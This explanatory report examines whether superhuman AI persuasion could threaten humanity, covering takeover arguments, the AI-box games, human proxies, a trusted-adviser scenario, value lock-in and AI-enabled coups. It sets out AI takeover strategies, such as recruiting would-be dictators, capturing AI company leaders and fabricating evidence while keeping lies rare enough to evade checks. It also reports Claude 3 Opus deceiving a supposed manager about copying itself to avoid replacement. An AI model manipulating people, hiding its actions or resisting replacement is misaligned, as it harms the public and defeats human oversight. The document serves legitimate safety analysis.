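# Would a superhuman AI that can exploit human psychology be an existential threat?

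## The question and its terms

Some researchers believe that an AI that can exploit human psychology could wipe out humanity or permanently end people's control over their future. Others expect the harm to be far less severe. The question is part of AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. The answer depends as much on how people behave as on what AI can do.

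The worry starts from chatbots, AI systems that hold conversations in ordinary language. People ask them about contracts and homework, and also about rashes, debts and things they have told nobody else. Suppose that one such system talks in private with a large share of humanity and remembers what each person has told it. From millions of other conversations it can guess much of what the person left out: which compliment works, what old shame still stings, what it would take to change a vote or get hold of a password. Suppose also that it uses this knowledge more skilfully than any politician or con artist who ever lived. No such system exists today. The argument that one could end in catastrophe has six steps:

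1. An AI system reaches very many people.
2. It can model each of them, including their secrets, desires and fears.
3. It gets better at influencing them, until it clearly outdoes the best human persuaders.
4. It has harmful aims, or somebody gives it harmful aims.
5. Its influence over people turns into real power, such as control of money, computers, armies or governments.
6. Nobody can undo the result.

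One can accept or reject each step separately. Someone might accept that AI will become more persuasive than any human but reject the fourth step because they expect developers to give their systems decent aims. Someone else might accept the first five steps but reject the last, because many rulers have talked their way into power and later lost it. The second step is probably the least necessary, because a demagogue on the radio can persuade listeners without knowing anything about them individually, and an AI might also succeed with a single message for everyone.

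The fourth step covers two situations. In the first, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the second, a persuasion system does exactly what its owner wants, but the owner is someone like a dictator. If the power ends up with the machine, the fifth and sixth steps together describe a takeover, in which an AI system gains control that humans cannot take back. Writers who accept the conclusion disagree about how it would come about, and some expect a ruined future without an AI takeover.

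One way to estimate the probability of a chain like this is to multiply the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones held. If each step has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of one in 64, or under 2 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the result is 53 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the method is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into more steps and ignoring how much they depend on each other. For instance, a system with harmful aims and great skill would presumably work on extending its own reach, so the first two make the third more likely. The multiplication does show that two people who differ modestly on each step can disagree greatly about the overall danger.

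### How many people AI already reaches

The first step is the least disputable. OpenAI reported in October, in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026), that more than 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, use its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. Growth has been quick. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit, put weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026, and a billion active users of OpenAI's models by the end of July.

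The company's figure may count some people more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities acknowledged this in a footnote. The researchers counted people with accounts by their logins and visitors without accounts by their browser cookies, so one person could appear twice by having two accounts, or by using a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of the number of distinct people. The error would have to be enormous to matter for the argument, though, because even half of 1.2 billion is a larger audience than any human adviser has ever had, and that excludes people who use only rival chatbots.

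These users are spread widely but unevenly. More than half of ChatGPT's adult users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America at the start of 2026. Advertisers also pay to influence ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI counted over 100,000 that had run campaigns there in a little more than eight months.

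Users talk to separate copies of a few models, and a copy talking with one user does not ordinarily know what other users have told other copies. Reach in this sense therefore does not mean one mind carrying out a single plan across a billion conversations. But the copies share the same trained dispositions, so a tendency to steer people in some direction would turn up in every conversation at once, even without coordination.

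### Persuasion and manipulation

This report defines persuasion broadly, as changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, treats persuasion as a loose family of abilities that includes winning an argument, building a relationship over months, capturing someone's attention, changing how they see themselves, and founding a religion.

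It also includes changing what people expect of each other. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. If enough generals come to believe this, it becomes true, even if none of them has changed his mind about whether the coup is a good idea. Linch excludes crude payment and crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone.

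Manipulation is a narrower term. It means influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Bengio and colleagues define it similarly, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They note that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

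Two conversations that they reproduce show why. The first is plain manipulation. Researchers had instructed an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to defend its goal at all costs, and then showed it messages suggesting that its developers were about to replace it. When a supposed manager asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model reasoned privately in favour of vagueness and distraction, then denied that it could copy itself. In the second, a participant believed that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. OpenAI's GPT-4 replied that steel does not have to melt to fail, and that it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. Anyone can look that up, so this is a good example of rational persuasion. Yet the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to weaken the participant's belief, so the conclusion was fixed before the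 conversation began. If the participant did not know about the instruction, it is unclear whether their awareness was "full".

True statements can greatly change people's decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, gives an example. A judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

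The prosecutor in the example influences the judge only by choosing what to investigate. Nobody lies, and the judge reasons correctly. An AI that decides which studies to look up and which facts to mention is in the prosecutor's position, with the added advantage that its user usually cannot see how it chose.

It is also hard to decide whether manipulation must be intentional. Sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, can distort their judgement without any plan to do so. Linch still counts it as persuasion, because training can favour habits that influence people even if the system never sets out to influence them. Defining manipulation as intentional would exclude such cases, but dropping that requirement might include a good deal of ordinary tact.

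The vagueness causes practical problems, because a developer who wants to train manipulation out of a model must first define it. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful applications in education and emotional support. The exact boundary matters less for the six-step argument, because an AI could in principle cause an equally large disaster by persuading people with arguments that they had inspected and accepted.

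### What would count as superhuman

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers, and calls them crude:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating;
- the human peak, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person;
- superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the human peak on several important dimensions.

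No one person belongs to the third tier in every specialty. Clinton, for example, did not have all of Zhou Enlai's abilities. A system that only equalled the best person in each specialty would therefore combine abilities that no human has ever combined, yet it would not meet the definition of the fourth tier. The definition also specifies "several important dimensions". AI has already beaten expert persuaders in experiments with short conversations, but that is only one dimension, and it is little evidence of whether AI could hold a political coalition together for ten years.

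A superhumanly persuasive AI would be substantially better than Clinton at politics and Zhou at diplomacy, but it would not need mind control. Linch explicitly sets aside "hypnosis machines" and what some writers call cognitive exploits, which are inputs that would hijack human thinking the way a hacker's code hijacks a program. Such an AI would still fail to persuade many people, just as Clinton won two presidential elections with less than half of the popular vote in each. The argument requires a system that can persuade enough people, or the right people, often enough, so showing that no sequence of words can compel an unwilling listener would not refute it.

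### Existential catastrophes and risk factors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in 2002: the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since both cover human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

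Both definitions depend mainly on permanence. A war that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, but a global tyranny that could never fall would be one even if it killed hardly anyone. Ord also allows for a case in which people are locked into a terrible future that most of them want. Persuasion makes this case harder to dismiss, since a good enough persuader could make people want such a future.

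An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself being one. Ord's leading example is war between great powers. Such a war could end with most people alive, but it might drive governments to build more dangerous weapons and to stop cooperating against other dangers. Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the current risk with the risk if the factor were as small as possible. For example, if the chance of an existential catastrophe this century were 10 percent, but would be 9 percent if there were no prospect of great-power war, the prospect of war would contribute one percentage point.

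AI manipulation could be a risk factor even if it never led to a takeover. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that manipulative content could erode public trust in sources of information, and people who don't trust those sources may be unable to agree on how to respond to a pandemic or to AI. Calling manipulative AI an "existential threat" may therefore mean that it could destroy humanity's prospects by itself, or only that it would make some other disaster more likely. Someone who denies that it is an existential threat may be denying only the first claim, and so might not disagree with someone who means the second.

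Some grave harms are neither catastrophes of this kind nor risk factors for them. Bengio and colleagues note that some people have taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations into these cases were still under way when they wrote. If a chatbot contributed to such a death, that would justify lawsuits and changes to the product. But it would not threaten humanity's survival, and there is no obvious way it would make such a threat more likely.

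## The case that a manipulative AI could take over

An AI could take control of the world by getting enough of the right people to act for it, since people already have the money, factories and weapons it would seem to need. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the worry as one about timing, because an AI that could not yet do much by itself might already be able to talk people into doing things for it. Tadepalli doubts that today's systems have much of this influence outside experiments, but some industry leaders expect it to come. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive AIs would get the better of many people, possibly including him.

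### Where the argument came from

An old answer to fears about AI was to keep it "in a box", on sealed hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to humanity, thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its way out. In 2002 he turned the dispute into a game. One player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including dropping out of character and answering "no" to everything. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count as a win. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays them a small sum.

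Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both let him out. He wrote down most of the rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

Nobody else knows how he did it, because the players agree to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from reading the conversation and deciding that it would never have worked on them. The secrecy also means that nobody else can check whether a real AI could have used the same argument, or whether it worked only because the gatekeeper knew that nothing dangerous would get out. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games for larger stakes and lost two. Another player, Tuxedage, also lost two games in one later round. In one of these, the gatekeeper discussed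 the rules at length beforehand to rule out loopholes, then held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

At most, then, a few people who felt sure they could not be persuaded were wrong. The game may also be harder for the AI than a real escape, because the AI has to persuade one particular person whose only job is to refuse. Yudkowsky mentions in his rules that if security were lax, a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone.

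In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. In Bostrom's scenario, this matters most during a period of covert preparation, when the AI has already improved itself enormously and is pretending to be nice. After that it acts openly, and it might begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

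Bostrom counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, whereas Linch calls an AI's persuasion superhuman if it clearly beats the best individuals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom took for granted that much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not control how mice live.

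Later writers relied less on overwhelming intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires only that an AI outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring significant power today, such as persuasion and manipulation. Kaj Sotala warns in *Some conceptual highlights* (2018) that people who think only about superintelligence might overlook a comparatively "dumb" AI with one crucial ability, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare.

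### Human proxies

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even an AI only slightly better at persuasion than the best humans could take over through human proxies, people who act on its behalf, knowingly or not. It answers a sceptic who thinks that power behaves like an efficient market. On this view, anyone who reaches for too much power meets resistance, because a society, unlike a computer program under attack, notices strange events and adapts. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte overcame that resistance with ordinary human abilities, so a superintelligence could help someone else do the same.

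The AI would begin by finding people who want power and have some chance of getting it. It would back many of them at once, drop those who got nowhere, and put more effort into those who made progress. Eventually one of them might take over a country. That dictator could order people to build the power plants, factories and machines the AI needed, just as dictators of the last century could order their subjects to build whatever the army needed. Once the AI could maintain and defend itself, it would no longer need the dictator or anyone else. This last step assumes that an AI could eventually manage without human labour, which is itself disputed.

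One objection is that even dictators never controlled everything, since they depended on generals, officials and an economy. The essay answers that they still had enough control to complete major projects, such as Stalin's atomic bomb. It adds that AI surveillance would help a future dictator keep subordinates obedient.

The more serious objection is that these men were lucky. Thousands of people have wanted to rule their countries, and historians remember the few who happened to be in the right place during a war or a collapse. If nobody can steer towards such an outcome on purpose, an AI can't either. The essay makes several replies:

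- Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and an AI could also wait.
- Crises can be made. The essay describes much of Leninism as advice on how to destabilise a stable society.
- AI may cause the next crisis anyway, for example by putting very many people out of work.
- Dictators have wanted power unusually openly and pursued it cleverly. Lenin and Hitler even published their plans years in advance. The essay takes this as evidence that skill and intention had much to do with their success.

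The last reply is weak. Lottery winners are far more likely than other people to have bought a ticket, but that does not make winning a skill. Ambition could likewise be necessary for becoming a dictator without making success likely, since all the failed revolutionaries had it too. The portfolio is a better answer to the objection because it works even if success is mostly luck. Someone who can buy enough tickets doesn't need to know which one will win. But the portfolio requires that one failed plot not endanger the rest. If the police uncovered a plot and found that a chatbot had planned it, they would look for others, and the sceptic's point about societies adapting would apply to the whole portfolio at once.

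*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects other cases in which a small group took over a large society. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire by allying with peoples who resented its rule. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks quietly occupied Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations while their newspapers and agitators presented the takeover as inevitable. These are imperfect precedents for takeover by persuasion, because Cortés also relied on terror and torture, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease. The Bolsheviks come closest, though they had their own armed organisation.

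A would-be dictator also needs followers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* acknowledges that adults are hard to convert, and that religions have grown largely through births and conquest. But it argues that a god who answers prayers would attract converts much more easily than one who doesn't. It also points to people who already act in a chatbot's interest, even though doing so harms them greatly. One reader of the essay imagined a smaller following, in which a handful of talented people become attached to a likeable AI. They might help it win the favor of a politician who dislikes computers, improve its capabilities, or discredit people who want to restrain it. The reader thought that five people with different skills, all trusting the same go-between, could be formidable, but conceded that the engineers and security experts such a plan would need seem unusually unlikely to fall for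 chatbots.

The followers might not have to be deluded. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, compares a persuader to a share dealer, who buys from people who want to sell, sells to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference in price. Both customers are better off. An AI could likewise search for actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, then present true evidence that the person would gain. For example, it might tell an unhappy engineer about a better job at a company where the AI needs an ally. Binder argues that this honest method sets a minimum for how persuasive an AI could be, and that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, even this minimum is probably well above human ability.

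Binder's argument makes the proxy route more plausible because the AI would not need unusually gullible people. It also shows that honest reasons are a limited safeguard, because the engineer who confirms that the salary is higher still can't tell what a thousand such job changes will do together.

AI systems have begun to manipulate people outside persuasion experiments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions a July incident in which an Anthropic system socially engineered humans (manipulated them into giving access, information or help), though this falls far short of raising a political movement.

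### Recruits and named targets

How hard it is for an AI to find proxies depends on whether it can use anyone who is willing or needs one particular person. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 1,000 would do serious work for an AI that approached them. If the AI approaches 10,000 people chosen at random, it will get about 10 recruits, and its chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 22,000. But if it needs one particular person, and knows nothing special about them, its chance of recruiting them is 0.1 percent, no matter how many other people it approaches.

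At the same rate, a system with a billion users would have a million potential recruits, but also many people who might turn it in. Of the 10,000 people in the example, about 9,990 refuse. If only 1 in 1,000 of these tells somebody, the AI gets about 10 reports along with its 10 recruits. This favours an AI that can sound people out during ordinary conversations without revealing what it is looking for.

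An AI that acts through human proxies needs recruits, and at the start it hardly matters who they are. But to control a company through its chief executive, or a government through a minister, it needs a specific person. It therefore has to find someone in a key position who is much more susceptible than average, or find a way to raise its chances with whoever holds the position.

### A few key people

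*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the leaders of AI companies "the first and most obvious targets" and suggests that they are probably much easier to manipulate than most people. People who expect AI to turn out badly are less likely to end up running such a company, and people tend to think well of things they helped to make. The essay suggests that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might trust an AI that seemed to be the benevolent machine he has hoped for. It also notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly shown interest in handing over to an AI chief executive.

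These are guesses about two men's characters, and one could guess the opposite. The leaders of AI companies have heard more warnings about manipulative AI than almost anyone, and they employ people to look for it. Still, the essay is right that the 0.1 percent figure need not apply to them. They spend more time with the most advanced systems than a random member of the public, and a system trained inside the company could learn a lot about the company's leader.

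An AI that won the cooperation of a leading AI company's chief executive would gain a great deal of power. Programmers around the world use the leading companies' models to write code, so the AI could slip spyware into software that runs nearly everywhere. According to the essay, this would give it an intelligence network to rival that of the US National Security Agency. It could also look for recruits through the company's chatbot. The chief executive could presumably also influence how the company trains its next model and who gets to inspect it, which might matter more than the spyware.

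Colleagues could try to remove a leader who had come under an AI's influence, but they might fail even if they had the formal right to do it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and within five days Altman was back with a different board. However, he returned because employees and investors supported him. They might feel differently about a chief executive who seemed to be taking orders from an AI, so the AI would have to hide its influence or win over many of them too.

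Governments also limit how much power a company can gain. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader account for about 8 percentage points, mainly because the government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, such as one who works with a leading AI company. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model and assume that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, so they do not measure the risk from a misaligned AI. But the government could also stop a misaligned AI that had captured only a company. The AI would probably need to capture a second specific person, in government. If the two attempts were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of success,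 both would succeed only 1 percent of the time.

### The trusted adviser

An AI would have a much better chance of persuading a particular person if that person already relied on it every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should imagine a persuasive AI as an excellent adviser whom it would be foolish to ignore, rather than as a salesman.

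The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI wants to get rid of a longtime human adviser. The AI tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, other sources seem to confirm this. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report that makes his foreign policy advice look consistently bad. Angry constituent emails, some real and some fake, arrive about an issue he said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives the weakest it can find. The politician has also learned to listen to the AI, because the last time they dismissed one of its warnings, about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

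The politician believes the lie because the AI is nearly always right. People trust a source that has served them well, and they rely on what colleagues and authorities believe. The politician's colleagues use the same AI and increasingly treat it as an authority. The AI can use the kind of evidence that has convinced the politician before and frame a request as good for the voters and for re-election. A politician who insisted on checking everything would work more slowly than rivals who didn't, and might lose to them.

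Such an AI would have to keep its lies rare, because each one adds to the risk of getting caught. Suppose the politician independently checks 1 claim in 20, chosen at random, and that a check always exposes a lie. A single lie then has a 95 percent chance of getting through. Ten lies have about a 60 percent chance of all getting through, and a hundred have less than a 1 percent chance. In reality, people look harder at claims that surprise them. The essay allows for this by limiting what the AI could achieve. It could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as a trusted colleague's betrayal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. It also might not have to lie outright if it could highlight the evidence that suited it and leave out the rest.

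The essay considers three objections: that governments will be slow to adopt AI, that people stubbornly resist what they have reasons not to believe, and that the truth will come out. Against the first, it notes that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Against the second, it argues that people who rely on AI will have strong reasons to believe it, whatever it claims. Against the third, it argues that people have often kept false beliefs despite attempts to correct them, and that an AI that filters and summarises a politician's reading can keep corrections from reaching the politician. A rival AI might expose the lie, but according to the essay, it probably would not always be willing or well placed to do so.

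A reader's comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a real case in which British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, partly because of evidence that an AI had made up, including a previous visit to Britain that never happened. The case supports both sides. The false evidence passed through an official process and affected a public decision, even though no AI was trying to deceive anyone, but people found out and the local police chief resigned. An AI that lied deliberately would choose claims that were harder to check than whether a football match took place.

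Another reader raised a stronger objection, that politicians have always relied on technical advisers who have different aims from theirs, exaggerate the threats they specialise in and have political biases. The reader said that this causes problems but has not been deadly to democracies. The essay's author replied that human advisers had trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. A very capable AI would advise a large part of the government, act as everyone's assistant, and stand between them and most of what they read. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI, but said that the problem was then its competence and should not be called "persuasion".

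The disagreement about the name affects which protections would work. If the AI's influence comes from competence, testing how well it argues will not reveal the danger, and people immune to flattery and rhetoric are no safer than anyone else.

The same reader asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that no human adviser could have. The author had no particular guess, but suggested that many decisions might be harmless individually and catastrophic together. Getting rid of the advisers who distrust AI could be one of them. This is the least developed part of the argument, because the essay does not explain how decisions like this would lead to an AI controlling an army. It does argue that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, on decisions that matter, while people may have to stay on guard all the time.

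### Whether persuasion would come first

In December 2026, Linch argued that persuasion is one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, and that many people in AI safety treat it as just one concern among many. Linch says that today's systems are already well within the human range at persuasion, and argues that AI could significantly surpass the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch's central claim is that many of the most likely and earliest ways for an AI to take over depend heavily on superhuman manipulation. Linch also thinks such manipulation could be catastrophic without a takeover, and concludes that people should do much more to prevent or counteract it.

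The argument depends largely on the order in which AI gains its abilities. If an AI becomes a superhuman persuader while it is still mediocre at research and engineering, its best route to power is to influence people. Linch wrote most of the article before a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. After that report and other news, Linch added a note that superhuman persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. In the note, Linch also leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority.

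An AI that could automate AI research might soon be superhuman at hacking and weapons design as well, so it would have less need to spend years cultivating dictators. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also predicts that an AI would find far quicker paths to power, and uses the dictators to show that at least one path exists. The trusted adviser route, by contrast, becomes more plausible. The politician's AI in that example already outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. Such an AI would have the record of success that makes people defer to it, and it would have a reason to use their trust as long as it still depended on them for chips, electricity and permission.

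## The case that manipulation could ruin the future without a takeover

Humanity could permanently lose most of its prospects even if no AI ever tried to take control. People might use persuasive AI on each other until they could no longer reason together, or a few might use it to gain power that nobody could take back. Either could happen without misaligned AI, because systems that did exactly what their users asked could still cause harm if the requests were harmful, or if many individually harmless requests had a harmful combined effect.

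### Worse collective judgement

AI could improve persuasion faster than people learn to resist it. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo (2020) considered this possibility in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Most of the tools in the essay are mundane. Some analyse audiences so that propagandists can target them, and some choose what people read. A "coach" reads someone's conversations with another person and suggests what to say next.

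Followers of an ideology can use such tools on each other to retain members and on outsiders to recruit them. A large movement has more money and more data about people, so it can build better tools and grow further. Kokotajlo expects this to leave the world with fewer ideologies, each stronger and more uniform. Their followers would be more likely to refuse compromises and suppress inconvenient science, possibly just when everyone needed to agree on how to handle advanced AI.

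Small advantages could matter because they compound. Kokotajlo thinks even a 10 percent increase in how fast an idea spreads would be a big deal. Suppose two movements start at the same size, and one's growth factor is 10 percent larger than the other's in every round of recruitment. After 25 rounds, the faster-growing movement is about 11 times as large as the other. Real movements run out of people to recruit, and their rivals copy what works, so this example is a reason to take small effects seriously, not a forecast.

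Kokotajlo labels the essay speculation, and he expects progress to be gradual and defences to improve too. He predicts "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true. He gives a 5 percent chance that the problem is more important than preventing misaligned AI.

In this account, the lasting loss comes from some other disaster that a wiser society would have prevented, such as a world war or a takeover by a misaligned AI. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the last day people can still prevent the disaster, which may come long before the disaster does. A society that is slow to notice problems will have done less to prevent the disaster by that day.

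Perhaps the truth would win more often if every side of a debate had an excellent advocate. Kokotajlo considers this possible but unlikely, since he doesn't think the internet has had that effect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful. They expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, because it can check facts, make forecasts and give good advice, and because customers will probably prefer honest models. But they also warn that anyone could use AI to do the work of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers in defense of any falsehood.

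MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the opposite danger, that people stop listening to arguments at all. This would be a sensible reaction to a machine that can argue convincingly for anything. If one AI correctly warns a minister that a new technology is dangerous, and another makes an equally fluent case that it is safe, a minister who can't tell which is right may ignore both and carry on as before. They worry about this especially because AI research might uncover important truths that are unwelcome, as the theory of evolution once was. Manipulation could therefore do damage even if it never changed anybody's mind.

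### Values fixed too early

People might also trust their own side's AI completely and dismiss everyone else's. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argues that persuasion could do lasting damage in this way even if researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense that AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. People may want things that ruin their ability to change their minds later.

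Many people want to pass on their beliefs intact but often fail. Children leave their parents' religion and converts lose interest. Whether a belief survives also depends partly on luck and partly on whether it is true. Highly persuasive AI could help people pass on their beliefs more reliably, and make luck and truth matter less. Barnes imagines AI tutors that schools optimise to instil an ideology, and a virtual preacher that helps believers keep their faith. Ideologies whose followers used AI aggressively would spread at the expense of others. People would then have good reason to fear that a rival's AI might manipulate their children, so they would allow only approved material at home. That would make it even harder for anyone to leave. Barnes thinks that, in the extreme case, humanity could end up in completely isolated ideological groups or under stable authoritarian governments.

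This could be a terrible loss even if everyone were content. If people in 1700 had fixed their values forever, they would have kept slavery, and people today are probably making moral mistakes they haven't noticed. If people could no longer reconsider their values, they couldn't correct those mistakes and might carry them into everything they later built.

This could happen even if nobody involved is a zealot. Barnes points out that it is much easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain correctly, because a developer can ask people whether an answer convinced them but needs an expert to check whether it was right. Systems that learn from customers' approval will therefore tend to be sycophantic and confirm what their users already believe. A reader of the essay added that the problem is probably worst in philosophy, where people can say whether an argument persuaded them but agree little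 on what would make it correct. Training AI to be truthful would help, but Barnes warns that even a careful attempt could lock in current biases, since somebody has to decide what counts as true.

According to Barnes, an AI would only need people to trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wore off, so it would not have to convert anyone permanently in one conversation. An everyday assistant could earn that trust by usually being right, as the politician's AI adviser did, until users let it filter their news. Barnes gave a 30 percent chance that developers could build an assistant with this effect on about half of its users at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. Barnes gave a 15 percent chance for an AI that half of people would come to trust above other sources despite a warning that it might be lying, and called both numbers "very made-up".

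The outcome could depend on whether persuasive AI systems or honest assistants spread first. Barnes suspects there is a point of no return, after which the owners of persuasive systems could take over any effort to certify honest ones. But if people adopted honest assistants first, the assistants could filter out manipulation when it arrived. That makes the danger more avoidable than it may sound, though people would have to act before the harm was obvious.

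Barnes was unsure whether persuasion is a threat of its own, one example of how hard alignment is, or just one of many things that will change the world. Barnes estimated that persuasion, treated as a separate problem, is perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment problem. For someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, this would add about 1 percentage point. Barnes also suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failures would involve significant persuasion across society. This second estimate is higher because it includes disasters in which persuasion is only one of several causes.

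Kokotajlo replied that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities and neglected mundane ones that were bad enough. He described a world in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any charming AI companions. Ideologies with the latest tools would gain followers from those without them and become more dogmatic. This scenario requires less advanced technology, but it also leads less directly to permanent loss, because a dogmatic society can still change.

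### Persuasion in the hands of a few people

A small group could use AI to seize a country and perhaps keep it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) mostly describes coups that depend on robot soldiers or hacking, but persuasion could help in two ways.

A superhumanly persuasive AI could win elections for whoever controls it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts the country's most advanced AI under a new agency and gains exclusive access to superhuman skill in persuasion, political strategy and law. The ruling party wins landslide victories with messages tailored to different audiences. The leader then prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. Eventually the leader controls public opinion so thoroughly that dissolving the legislature meets no serious resistance. Exclusive access matters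 a great deal here, because an opposition with the same AI could answer the messages, spot the legal tricks and perhaps expose the fake attack.

Persuasion could also make a coup look inevitable, as in Linch's example of the general who thinks all the others support one. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. Officers could phone each other and discover the lie, but the plotters may need only a few hours. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

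A group that gained power could still lose it. Forethought argues that the new rulers could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal only to them, so that strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten them. They could even replace the allies who had helped them. If this happened in the country that led the world in AI, they might also gain control of other countries. Persuasion matters little in these later steps, because a group with a loyal robot army could manage without it. Without one, a group that relied on persuasion would still depend on people who might turn against it.

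### A slow loss of human influence

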